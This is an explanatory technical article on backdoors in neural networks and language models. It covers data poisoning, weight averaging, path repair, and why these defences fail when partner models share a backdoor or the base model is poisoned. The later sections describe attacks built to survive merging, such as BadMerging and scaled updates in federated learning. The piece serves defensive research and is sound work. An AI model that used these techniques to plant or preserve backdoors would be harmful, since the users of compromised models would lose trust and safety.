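# When averaging or connecting models fails to remove a backdoor: assumptions and failure conditions

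## How averaging and path training are meant to remove a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an output chosen by the attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on a classifier of US street signs, which mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a certain sticker was on it. The attack targets a user who pays somebody else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. Such a user will normally test the network on held-out examples before accepting it, but those examples contain no triggers, and the backdoored classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean street signs. Inspecting the architecture does not reveal the backdoor either, because the attacker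 has to keep the design that the user specified, so the backdoor is in the same weights that the network uses for ordinary inputs.

Weight averaging and path repair are meant to remove a suspected backdoor from a downloaded network by changing its weights. Weight averaging replaces each weight with its mean over several models. Path repair, also called mode connectivity repair (MCR), trains a curve through weight space from the suspect network to another one and keeps a point on that curve. Much of the appeal of both methods is that they need neither the original training data nor knowledge of the trigger. Both have worked in some published experiments and failed in others, depending on whether a few assumptions held.

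### Planting and measuring a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. As NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the basic method, the attacker adds a small patch, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used this method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They put a white block in the bottom right corner of a random 10% of the training images, relabelled them all as class 1, and trained a network in the ordinary way. Training lowers the average loss over all the images, and the easiest way to lower it on the altered ones is to predict class 1 whenever the white block appears. The remaining 90% keep the network accurate on its real task. In text, the trigger may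 be a rare string such as "cf", an inserted sentence or an unusual grammatical construction.

Attackers of language models can succeed with far less than the ten per cent poisoning rate used in laboratory experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. When the trigger was present, the resulting 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on the user's machine about 92% of the time.

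Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, count only test inputs whose true label differs from the target, since a class 1 picture that the network puts in class 1 is evidence of nothing. If T is the function that adds the trigger, M the model and y* the target label, then:

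attack success rate = P( M(T(x)) = y* | true label ≠ y* )

Zhao and colleagues plot the attack failure rate, which is one minus the success rate, so a higher curve in their figures means a better defense. Chat models write free text, so measuring the success rate requires deciding which replies count as successful attacks. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a strong language model makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether a reply is abusive or refuses without a valid reason.

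Even an unpoisoned network scores above zero on this measure. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Here's a Free Lunch* for five text attacks on SST-2, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. Their clean model gave the attacker's target label, "negative", to 8.6% of the positive reviews that contained rare-word triggers. The figure for the BITE attack was 41.4%.

The difference probably comes from the triggers. Strings like "cf" have no meaning, so 8.6% should be close to the rate at which the classifier mistakes positive reviews for negative ones without a trigger. BITE uses ordinary words already associated with the target label, and Yan and colleagues allowed it up to 35 substitutions and insertions per hundred words. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a film described as brilliant "when it hits its mark" becomes one that feels special "even after it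 misses its mark", so a classifier that calls the new version negative may be right.

The floor is usually lower on images. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured attack success on CIFAR-10 networks that had seen at most ten poisoned images, and those it accepted as clean controls scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. It rejected any that scored 5% or more, so the true range is somewhat wider. A repair has therefore failed only to the extent that attack success stays above what a clean model scores on the same triggered inputs. A rate of 45% after repair would be a serious failure for the white block on CIFAR-10 but close to the best possible result for BITE on SST-2.

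### Weight averaging

Averaging is the simplest form of model merging, which practitioners first used to improve models or to combine the skills of several. Arora and colleagues proposed it as a defence. Let Wₚ be the weights of the suspect model and W₁ to Wₙ₋₁ the weights of the partner models, which the defender collects from elsewhere, for instance from a public model hub. The repaired weights are:

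W′ = (1/n)(Wₚ + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁)

The defender does no training and needs no data. In the main experiments, Arora and colleagues made each model by separately fine-tuning the same pretrained language model, BERT.

The idea behind the formula is dilution. Suppose that the same fine-tuning without poison would have produced the weights W₀, and call the difference that the poison made B, so that Wₚ = W₀ + B. Then:

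W′ = (1/n)(W₀ + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁) + B/n

If the partners are free of this backdoor, everything in the bracket is too, and the backdoor remains only as B/n. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied B directly in *Backdoor Vectors*, treating it as related to the task vector, which is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base model. When they added growing multiples of B to a clean image model, attack success rose sharply while clean accuracy held steady. Averaging relies on a steep rise like this, because a moderate cut in the multiple can then remove most of the backdoor's effect. The multiples at which the steep rise occurs presumably differ between attacks.

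Arora and colleagues averaged six BERT models, one clean and five with different backdoors. On SST-2, mean attack success over the five attacks fell from 95.0% to 23.1%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.4% to 92.9%. The merged model's attack success was less than five points above the clean model's average of 18.4%.

Their smaller merges fit the dilution account fairly well. When they averaged each backdoored model with only the clean one, giving the backdoor a half share, mean attack success works out to 51.3%. When they averaged the five backdoored models without the clean one, giving each backdoor a one-fifth share, it was 25.5%. The other models in the merge changed along with the share, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the clean model contributed little beyond being one more model in the average.

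Applying the same six-model recipe to three other tasks shows how much the floor matters when interpreting the results. The tasks are detecting offensive tweets (OLID), sorting news items by topic (AG News), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). All figures are mean attack success over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Backdoored model | After averaging | Clean model | Points above the floor |
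|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 4.7 |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 8.1 |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 11.1 |

The result on QNLI is weaker than the one on OLID, even though attack success is lower (26.5% against 50.5%), because the QNLI figure is further above the clean model's rate. Arora and colleagues also merged a backdoored instruction-tuned language model with a clean one, which reduced attack success from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model.

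### Path repair

Averaging works on these BERT models because they all started from the same weights. Averaging networks that started from different random weights usually produces a model that performs badly. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports a test error of 90% in the middle of the straight line between two separately trained VGG-16 networks (an older design for image recognition), which is no better than guessing among ten classes. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight line of low loss between two networks typically requires either that they share the early part of their training or that one network's neurons be reordered to match the other's.

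What Garipov and colleagues discovered is that a simple bent path between two such networks can avoid the bad region, with nearly constant accuracy all the way along. Path repair borrows their construction. The two networks w₁ and w₂ stay fixed as endpoints. A third set of weights θ, the bend, pulls the curve towards itself without lying on it. For t between 0 and 1, the points of the curve are:

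φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂

This is a quadratic Bezier curve. In Garipov and colleagues' procedure, the bend θ starts at the midpoint between the endpoints. Each training step draws a random t, computes the weights φ(t), runs a batch of data through the network with those weights, and adjusts only θ to lower the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is the loss gradient at φ(t) multiplied by 2t(1−t), so θ moves most when t is near 1/2 and hardly at all when t is near 0 or 1.

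Zhao and colleagues turned this into a defence by training the curve only on clean data, a small set of trustworthy examples that the defender holds, and keeping a single point on the curve as the repaired network. A defender who has only one model can fine-tune a copy of it on the clean data and use the copy as the other endpoint.

For CIFAR-10 they reported the point t = 0.1. There the coefficients are 0.9² = 0.81 for w₁, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for θ and 0.1² = 0.01 for w₂. These numbers understate how much of the suspect network remains, because θ itself started out as half w₁. It helps to write the bend as the midpoint plus a deviation δ:

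θ = (w₁ + w₂)/2 + δ

Substituting this into the curve and collecting terms gives:

φ(t) = (1−t)w₁ + t·w₂ + 2t(1−t)δ

φ(0.1) = 0.90w₁ + 0.10w₂ + 0.18δ

Without δ, this point would lie on the straight line between the two networks, with nine tenths of the weight on the suspect one. That would dilute the backdoor only weakly. In the BERT merges, attack success stayed above 50% even when the backdoored model's share was one half. The other endpoint was no cleaner, since Zhao and colleagues had trained both on the same poisoned data. The repair must therefore come mainly from δ, which was learned from clean data.

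Moving the weights in a random direction does not remove the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the backdoored networks, on the scale of the difference between the two endpoints. This noise was a far larger disturbance than a step of one tenth along the line, yet the noisy versions of w₁ kept 97% attack success while their clean accuracy dropped to 21%.

δ is also unlikely to be small. Garipov and colleagues twice trained a path between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart. Their path had two straight segments joined at a bend, and the two trained bends ended up 29.6 apart. Both bends had started at the midpoint between the networks, so at least one had moved 14.8 or more.

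The results in 2020 were striking. The two backdoored VGG networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and attack success of 99.9% and 98%. After Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 had 88% clean accuracy, the same as an unpoisoned VGG network in their tests, and 1.1% attack success. That is about as low as the measure goes. Networks that they trained from scratch on clean images alone scored between 0.3% and 3.2%. Those networks also show why repair is worth the trouble, because 2,500 images were enough for only 50% clean accuracy when there was nothing to start from. (With fewer clean images the repaired network loses accuracy too.)

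In the same experiments, plain fine-tuning of a backdoored network on those 2,500 images gave 84% clean accuracy and 1.5% attack success. Clean training without the curve therefore accounted for nearly all of the removal in this case, and the curve added about four points of accuracy. The curve helped more with a ResNet, a newer design, on photographs of house numbers. Both methods kept 96% clean accuracy there, but fine-tuning left 14% attack success, while path repair at t = 0.2 left 2.5%.

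### The premises of the argument for repair

A defender who averages models or trains a path between them wants to conclude that the resulting network treats triggered inputs as a never-poisoned network would. The original experiments support that conclusion for the attacks and models tested. To apply it to a new suspect network, the defender needs most or all of the following assumptions.

1. The partner does not carry the same backdoor. If every model in an average contains the same B, the mean contains B at full strength. In Arora and colleagues' six-model merge each backdoor was present in one model only. Path repair seems to lean on this premise less, given that it worked between two networks with the same poison.

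2. The backdoor weakens when its share of the weights falls. This is the dilution argument for averaging. The evidence so far comes mostly from attacks whose designers were not trying to survive a merge.

3. The defender can combine the models neuron by neuron. Both formulas add the weights at one position in one network to the weights at the same position in another. The networks must therefore have the same shape, and for plain averaging the neurons at matching positions must also do similar work. A trained bend can steer around some mismatch of the second kind.

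4. Clean training moves the path away from the backdoor. Path repair depends on this most, and nothing in the training loss demands it, because the clean images contain no triggers. A curve could in principle have low loss on clean data and keep the backdoor along its whole length. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, find that this happens when both endpoints lie in one loss basin, a region within which a straight line can join models without a rise in loss.

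5. The defender can pick a good point without seeing the trigger. Zhao and colleagues could measure attack success all along the curve because they had made the trigger themselves. A real defender sees only clean accuracy, and the best t varied between their networks.

6. The attacker did not prepare for the defence. Both methods are public, and an attacker who expects one of them can train the backdoor to survive it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and success against ordinary attacks is weak evidence about it.

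7. Low attack success means removal. The measure records how a network responds to one known trigger at one moment. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) gives a reason for doubt: networks that several other repair methods had brought down to low attack success still lay close to the backdoored network in weight space.

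## What the partner models must not share with the backdoored model

Averaging keeps what the models have in common and shrinks what only some of them have, so it can weaken a backdoor in one model without harming the skill that all of them learned. For the same reason, it fails when the partners carry the same backdoor, or when every model inherited it from a common base model (the pretrained model that their makers fine-tuned). Path repair depends less on the partner being free of the backdoor, because training on clean data can change even what both endpoints share.

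### How much of a backdoor an average keeps

The weights of a fine-tuned model are the base weights plus a task vector. In the suspect model the task vector has two parts: cₚ, the change that the same fine-tuning would have made without poison, and β, the change that the poison made (B in the earlier dilution formula). Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, split the task vector of a compromised model in the same way. In symbols:

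Wₚ = W_base + cₚ + β

A clean partner has only a clean part. Suppose that m of the n models in an average carry the same β, counting the suspect. The average is then:

W′ = W_base + (mean of the n clean parts) + (m/n)β

A backdoor in the base model does not shrink at all. If W_base consists of clean weights plus a backdoor β₀, every one of the n models contains a copy of β₀, and the mean of n identical copies is β₀. For an average of six models, the formulas give:

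| Where the backdoor is | What the average keeps |
|---|---|
| In one of the six models | β/6 |
| In three of the six models | β/2 |
| In the base model | all of β₀ |

If three of six averaged models carry the backdoor, half of it remains, as much as when one carrier is averaged with a single clean model. To reduce it to one sixth, the share left by one carrier among six, the defender would need eighteen models, fifteen of them clean. If the backdoor is in the base model that they all share, adding partners does not reduce it.

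These formulas are exact for the weights, but a defender cares about outputs, and outputs need not scale in the same way. One reason is that layers multiply each other. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, worked through the case of a network with two layers and no activation function, whose output is W₂W₁x. If fine-tuning changes the layers by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the output changes by:

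(W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁)x

Averaging this network with its own base halves the first two terms but cuts the third to a quarter. Li and colleagues found that the third term was less than 4% of the other two together in two of the attention matrices of RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT.

For deeper networks, Zhu and colleagues bound how far a merged model's features can differ from the weighted mean of the two original models' features. If the two models were fine-tuned from the same base, are a distance d apart, and are merged with weights α and 1−α, the difference is at most α(1−α)Λd²/2, where Λ is the largest curvature of the network's output along the line between them. The bound is largest at α = 1/2 and grows with the square of the distance, so the weighted mean is a better guide to the merged model's features when fine-tuning has not moved the models far from their base.

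The larger departure from proportionality probably comes at the last step, where the classifier picks a label. Consider a positive film review with a trigger in it. The clean part of the weights pushes the score towards "positive" by some amount e, and the backdoor pushes it towards "negative" by s. Averaging multiplies s by the backdoor's share a, and e by some factor r. In this rough model, the attack succeeds when:

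a·s > r·e

For a single review, the attack stops working abruptly once a/r drops below e/s. Reviews differ in e/s, so attack success over a whole test set should follow an S-shaped curve. Under this model, attack success depends on r as well as a. If the partners push towards the right answer as hard as the suspect does, r stays near 1 and the backdoor weakens relative to that push. If a partner contributes nothing, a and r are both one half, so their ratio is still 1 and no decision changes.

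### Clean partners are not all equally good

Arora and colleagues merged BERT models trained on SST-2 film reviews, and their results show the curve for five attacks: BITE, BadNet (which inserts rare words), InsertSent (which inserts a fixed sentence), Syntactic (which uses a fixed sentence structure) and LWS (which replaces words with synonyms). Each backdoored model's share is a half when it is merged with one clean model, a fifth when the five backdoored models are merged, and a sixth when all six models are merged.

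| Attack | Full backdoor | Half share | Fifth share | Sixth share | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

If attack success rose linearly with the backdoor's share, a one-sixth share of the BadNet backdoor would leave it at about 24%, a sixth of the way from the clean model's 8.6% to 100%, but it left 12.7%. A half share would leave about 54%, and it left slightly more. These results roughly fit the expected S-shape. The effect also varies by attack. A one-fifth share of the InsertSent backdoor has almost no effect, while the same share of the LWS backdoor raises attack success 16 points above a clean model's.

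All the models in that table learned from SST-2. A defender often does not know what data a downloaded model was trained on, so Arora and colleagues also averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and Amazon product reviews. The results for BadNet were:

| Clean partners | Backdoor's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1/2 | 59.3% |
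| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5% |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8% |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3% |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 1/4 | 13.1% |

The backdoor's share alone does not predict attack success, which ranged from 59.3% to 99.5% across the first four rows even though the share was one half in each. Under the rough model, a partner trained on another dataset pushes less hard towards the right answer on SST-2 reviews, and r falls along with a.

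Subject matter cannot be the whole explanation, since IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews, and the model trained on IMDB was the worst partner. The amount of training may matter more. IMDB has by far the smallest training set of the three, so its model had probably moved least from the base model.

The IMDB partner did weaken the backdoor, although the row for that partner alone does not show it. Adding it to the Yelp partner lowered attack success from 84.8% to 53.8%. At the flat top of an S-shaped curve of attack success against backdoor strength, a backdoor can weaken considerably while the attack still succeeds nearly every time. A defender who saw no improvement with one partner would therefore have been wrong to give up on merging. With all three partners, the result was close to that of the six-model merge, and clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 92.5% for the backdoored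 model alone.

Pawlak and colleagues found that the partners' task mattered much more in image models. They used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, on a model trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). They then merged this model with two different sets of five clean models, giving every task vector a weight of 0.2 both times. The attack succeeded 35% of the time when the clean models had also learned CIFAR-100, and 99.9% of the time when they had learned other tasks, such as recognising cars, pets and traffic signs.

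How long each model trained also matters. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for 3, 6 and 9 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged them in pairs. Attack success remained highest, at 67.3%, when they averaged a model backdoored for 9 epochs with a clean one trained for 3. Longer training presumably makes β larger, and the short-trained partner does little to counteract it. The fraction of poisoned training data mattered less. Raising it from 1% to 20% increased the six-model result for LWS only from 26.8% to 32.0%.

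Using more partners makes up for much of this unevenness. When Arora and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of six models with mixed training lengths, attack success stayed near that of a clean model. They also merged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight BERT sentiment classifiers from the Hugging Face model hub, whose training was unknown. Attack success fell well below that of the backdoored model alone. This test is probably their closest to what a defender would do in practice, though nobody knows whether any of the eight classifiers had a backdoor of its own.

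### Why different backdoors dilute one another

Five backdoored models can clean each other, as in the fifth-share column above, even when all five attacks aim at the same label, "negative". This is possible because a backdoor has to both recognise its trigger and turn that recognition into the target label, and the five models have only the second step in common. That step does little harm without the first, since every sentiment classifier, clean or not, can output "negative" when the input warrants it. A review containing "cf" sets off the recogniser in the BadNet model, but the other four models never learned to react to that word, so averaging leaves the recogniser at about a fifth of its strength.

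A partner model with a different backdoor can remove less of an attack than a clean partner does. Li and colleagues averaged a BadNet model with one partner at a time, using RoBERTa-large on SST-2. BadNet's attack success rate was 39.3% with a clean partner, 56.3% with an InsertSent partner, 63.9% with a Syntactic partner and 74.0% with an LWS partner. The InsertSent partner had the same target label as BadNet, and when they changed its target to "positive", BadNet's success rate fell to 47.2%. A shared target label therefore seems to help the attacker somewhat. On AG News, however, an LWS partner weakened InsertSent more than a clean partner did (39.5% against 56.6%).

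Backdoors with different triggers can also overlap in the weights. Pawlak and colleagues trained a simple backdoor triggered by a white square, computed its β, and subtracted a multiple of it from a merge containing the BadMerging backdoor, which has a different trigger. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the BadMerging attack's success rate fell from 84.0% to 66.8%. The subtraction should not have helped if the two backdoors had nothing in common.

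These overlaps matter less in a larger merge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, when two partners instead of one were used, each carrying a different backdoor, BadNet's success rate was between 5.9% and 10.8%, compared with 4.1% for a clean model.

### Partners that carry the same backdoor

Arora and colleagues explain their results by saying that merging makes the backdoor a minority among the models. An attacker can prevent that by uploading several backdoored models under different names. They point out that people may also publish compromised models unknowingly, after training on a poisoned public dataset. If a popular dataset is contaminated, many of the models trained on it will have the same backdoor.

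In the BERT experiments, the best partners were models trained on the same dataset as the suspect, but these are also the most likely to share its poisoned data. Partners trained on other datasets are safer, but the defender needs more of them.

Most of the research assumes the problem away. Arora and colleagues allow compromised partners only if they are "backdoored by other patterns", while Pawlak and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes a single model. Direct tests of shared backdoors are few. Li and colleagues, who call the case underexplored, ran one with four RoBERTa-large models at a time, made up of two pairs with the same backdoor within each pair. The algebra predicts that this is no better than averaging two models, since 2/4 = 1/2. The results were:

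| Attacks | Two models, one of each | Four models, two of each |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet / InsertSent | 56.3% / 7.4% | 56.3% / 7.4% |
| BadNet / LWS | 74.0% / 50.3% | 74.0% / 50.3% |
| BadNet / Syntactic | 63.9% / 29.0% | 63.9% / 29.0% |

Doubling the number of models did not help the defender, but adding one LWS model to the BadNet and InsertSent pair cut BadNet's success rate from 56.3% to 9.5%.

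However, this agreement is suspiciously close, because four separately trained models would be unlikely to reproduce six attack success rates to the last decimal. Each pair was probably one model counted twice. The average of four would then equal the average of two by definition, and the match would not be evidence about separately trained models. This explanation is not certain, since the clean accuracies differ by a tenth of a point in two of the three rows. The experiment still fairly represents an attacker who uploads copies of one model, but it is weaker evidence about a contaminated dataset from which different people train different models.

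The image experiments in the same paper bear on that second case, although Li and colleagues do not present them that way. They averaged pairs of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, one of which had a BadNet backdoor. That backdoor's success depended heavily on the partner:

| Partner of the BadNet model | BadNet attack success |
|---|---|
| Clean | 19.4% |
| WaNet | 13.8% |
| BATT | 10.1% |
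| PhysicalBA | 39.5% |

A clean model scored 10.1% on the same triggered images. The PhysicalBA partner stands out, probably because its trigger is nearly the same as BadNet's. Li and colleagues merged this pair in four ways, and each time the success rates of the two attacks differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the BadNet backdoor also kept a 58.5% success rate with a PhysicalBA partner, compared with 11.7% with WaNet and 0.1% with BATT.

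If the triggers do match on CIFAR-10, both models carry the backdoor, m/n is 1, and the formula predicts no dilution. Before merging, the two attacks succeeded 96.3% and 89.4% of the time. Averaging the models cut the success rate to 39.5%, less than half of either. Two separate training runs presumably store the same backdoor in partly different weights, so averaging still shrinks the part that does not overlap. The term (m/n)β is therefore close to a worst case, exact for copies of one model but too pessimistic for models that different people trained on the same poisoned data. Still, 39.5% is four times the rate for a clean model and twice the rate that remained after averaging with a clean partner.

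Sharing a trigger can help an attacker even when the target labels conflict. Li and colleagues averaged two BadNet models with the same rare-word trigger, one targeting "negative" and the other "positive". Attack success was 78.0% towards "negative", about twice the rate with a clean partner, and 2.4% towards "positive". One possible explanation is that the averaged model detected the trigger at nearly full strength, because both models had learned it, and then predicted the label more strongly linked to it.

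Li and colleagues propose switching modules instead of averaging them. Each module of the merged network, such as one attention matrix in one layer, comes whole from one of the source models. A search program arranges the modules so that neighbouring ones come from different models where possible, which is meant to stop a backdoor from passing from layer to layer. In the four-model test, this lowered BadNet's success rate from 56.3% to 32.0% when the other pair carried InsertSent. When the other pair carried LWS, BadNet's rate fell from 74.0% to 51.1%, but LWS's rose from 50.3% to 60.3%. Switching helps on the whole, but it does not bring a shared backdoor's success rate close to the clean model's level. It also relies on the backdoors being in different places in different models, which is not the case for copies of one model.

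### A backdoor in the base model

A poisoned base model is the worst case in the algebra. Defenders cannot avoid this risk by choosing more varied partners, because the models suitable for averaging are those with the same starting weights, and these would have inherited the same β₀. Attackers can compromise a base model through its training data, as Hu and colleagues did by poisoning a small part of a pretraining corpus.

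Fine-tuning may weaken the inherited backdoor. If it removes a fraction wᵢ of β₀ from model i, the averaged model keeps β₀ multiplied by one minus the mean of the wᵢ. Any cleaning therefore comes from the fine-tuning, and the averaged model is about as clean as the typical partner and less clean than the best one.

Averaging could even undo some of it. Pawlak and colleagues found that the task vectors of models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had a cosine similarity of 0.56 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated directions), while task vectors from different tasks had a similarity near zero. The mean of n task vectors of equal length L and pairwise similarity ρ has length:

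L·√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

For six models, the average is 0.80L from the base when ρ = 0.56 and 0.41L when ρ = 0. So an average of six models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks is less than half as far from the base as each of them is. If the base has a backdoor, averaging moves the weights back towards the backdoored base.

Weaknesses that nobody planted provide some evidence for this. An attacker who has the weights of a public base model can search for a small image patch that makes the base output a chosen class. Pawlak and colleagues tested such patches on merges of entirely clean models fine-tuned from CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model. The patches still worked, whereas an ordinary planted trigger had no effect because none of the models had learned it. The patches became less effective as more models joined the merge when all the models had the same task, but not when the tasks differed.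 This is what one would expect if merging unrelated models brings back the base's behaviour. A deliberately planted backdoor might persist better or worse under fine-tuning than these natural weaknesses, but averaging does not distinguish between them.

### Why a trained path can cope with shared poison

Path repair worked for Zhao and colleagues even though both endpoints were trained on the same poisoned images. When they repeated the experiment with 30% of the images poisoned for one network and 10% for the other, the backdoor again disappeared quickly along the path away from the endpoints.

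The formula for the curve shows what the training had to achieve. Suppose for simplicity that both endpoints contain the same β, so that w₁ = a₁ + β and w₂ = a₂ + β. With δ again standing for the distance that training moved the bend away from the midpoint, a point on the curve is:

φ(t) = (1−t)a₁ + t·a₂ + β + 2t(1−t)δ

The β has no coefficient, so without δ every point on the path would carry the whole backdoor, just as an average does. To cancel β exactly, δ would have to contain −2β in the middle of the path and about −5.6β at t = 0.1. The real case is easier, because Zhao and colleagues trained the endpoints separately and the backdoor presumably sat in different weights in each. Training also doesn't have to subtract the backdoor exactly, as long as it reaches weights where the trigger no longer has an effect.

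Averaging keeps a backdoor that all the models share, just as it keeps a skill they all share, because an average is a fixed function of the models and uses no data to distinguish the two. Training a connecting path uses clean images, which do distinguish them. As the path's bend moves, the loss on these images corrects any damage to the network's real task, but nothing corrects damage to the backdoor because no training image contains the trigger, so the backdoor can decay while the skill survives.

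Zhao and colleagues found some support for this account. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows where in the image the network is sensitive. The gradients of networks along the path were fairly similar to those of the endpoints on clean images, but less similar on triggered images. Away from the ends of the path, the networks also classified triggered images by their true content about as accurately as they classified clean ones. The gradients are consistent with a process that preserves performance on clean images and neglects the backdoor, though they do not explain why the backdoor decayed.

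Clean data alone is not enough. With 250 clean images of house numbers, fine-tuning a backdoored ResNet and training a path between two backdoored ResNets both gave 89% clean accuracy, but attack success was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% with the path. On CIFAR-10 with the same number of images, attack success was 20% after fine-tuning a ResNet and 2.3% with the path, although the path lost six points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning starts at the poisoned weights, where the clean loss is already almost low enough for training to stop. Path training has to find networks with low clean loss all along a curve between two solutions, so it probably moves further from either of them.

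If that is right, the success depends on both the clean data and the endpoints being separate solutions. Peng and colleagues' finding that a clean path can keep the backdoor when both endpoints lie in one loss basin also suggests this. Models fine-tuned from a common base often lie in one basin, which makes them suitable for averaging. Zhao and colleagues' result comes from a more favourable case, so a defender whose partner models all come from one poisoned base cannot count on path repair to succeed where averaging fails.

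## Backdoors built to survive averaging

Most of the averaging experiments so far used backdoors designed for models that users would run unchanged. Some backdoors designed to survive merging succeed more than 90% of the time after merges that almost completely remove ordinary ones. In two papers from 2026, merging causes harmful behaviour that was absent or much rarer in the separate models.

### What survival requires

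Someone who merges models chooses a coefficient for each task vector. Let τ be the task vector of the attacker's model, λ its coefficient, and P the sum of the partners' task vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The merged weights are:

W′ = W_base + λτ + P

A backdoor survives merging over a range of coefficients λ if attack success stays high for every λ in that range, with any partner models the person merging is likely to choose. Clean accuracy also has to stay normal, or nobody would use the model. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who contributes one model and doesn't know the partners' tasks, the merging method or its coefficients. The attacker does know the base model, because everyone fine-tunes the same public one.

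A claim that a backdoor survives merging means little without the range of λ over which it survives. Plain averaging of n models sets λ to 1/n. Task arithmetic, a common way to combine models with different skills, typically sets λ to 0.3 for every task vector, however many there are. A backdoor that survives at 0.3 may still fail when ten models are averaged, where λ is 0.1.

In the rough model of a single decision, an attack succeeds when the backdoor's remaining push, λs, exceeds the remaining push towards the right answer, r·e. An attacker can make s larger, so that enough of it remains after the merge. Alternatively, the attacker can find a trigger that pushes towards the target label even when the attacker's task vector is absent. If s₀ is that extra push, the condition becomes:

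s₀ + λs > r·e

Merging shrinks λs, but it largely spares s₀, which comes from the base model that every merge contains in full.

The precedent for enlarging s comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their own data and a server averages their updates. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan and colleagues had a malicious participant scale up its update so that averaging would shrink it to about the intended size. That attacker is better informed than one who uploads a model to a public hub because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a participant in federated learning knows the shared task and has access to information about the other participants' updates.

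### A trigger that works at small coefficients

Zhang and colleagues attacked merges of CLIP models, which classify a picture by comparing its features with those of each class name. They first examined why ordinary backdoors weaken as λ falls. At λ = 1, the features of triggered pictures formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the target class. As λ fell, the features moved back towards those expected from the pictures' real content, and at λ = 0 the trigger had no effect.

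BadMerging therefore starts at λ = 0, where the attacker looks for a small patch that makes the clean pretrained model predict the target class. The attacker then plants a backdoor with this patch as its trigger, so the attack also works at λ = 1. At values in between, the features lie roughly between those of the pretrained and poisoned models, but they can still fall outside the target class's region. To prevent this, the attacker trains on random blends of the two models' features so that the blends are also classified as the target class.

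Each merge in the main experiments combined the attacker's model, trained on CIFAR-100, with five clean models trained to recognise cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 before merging and its range after merging with five methods, including task arithmetic.

| Attack | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.2–5.0% |
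| TrojanNN | 100% | 1.6–8.4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 5.4–28.3% |
| Fitted patch, no planted backdoor | 0.5% | 11.5–52.3% |
| Blended training, ordinary trigger | 100% | 2.4–21.8% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 96.7–99.5% |

The patch covered 1% of the image. Under task arithmetic, the merged model's accuracy over all six tasks was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge. When the attacker's model was trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet instead, BadMerging succeeded at least 99.8% of the time.

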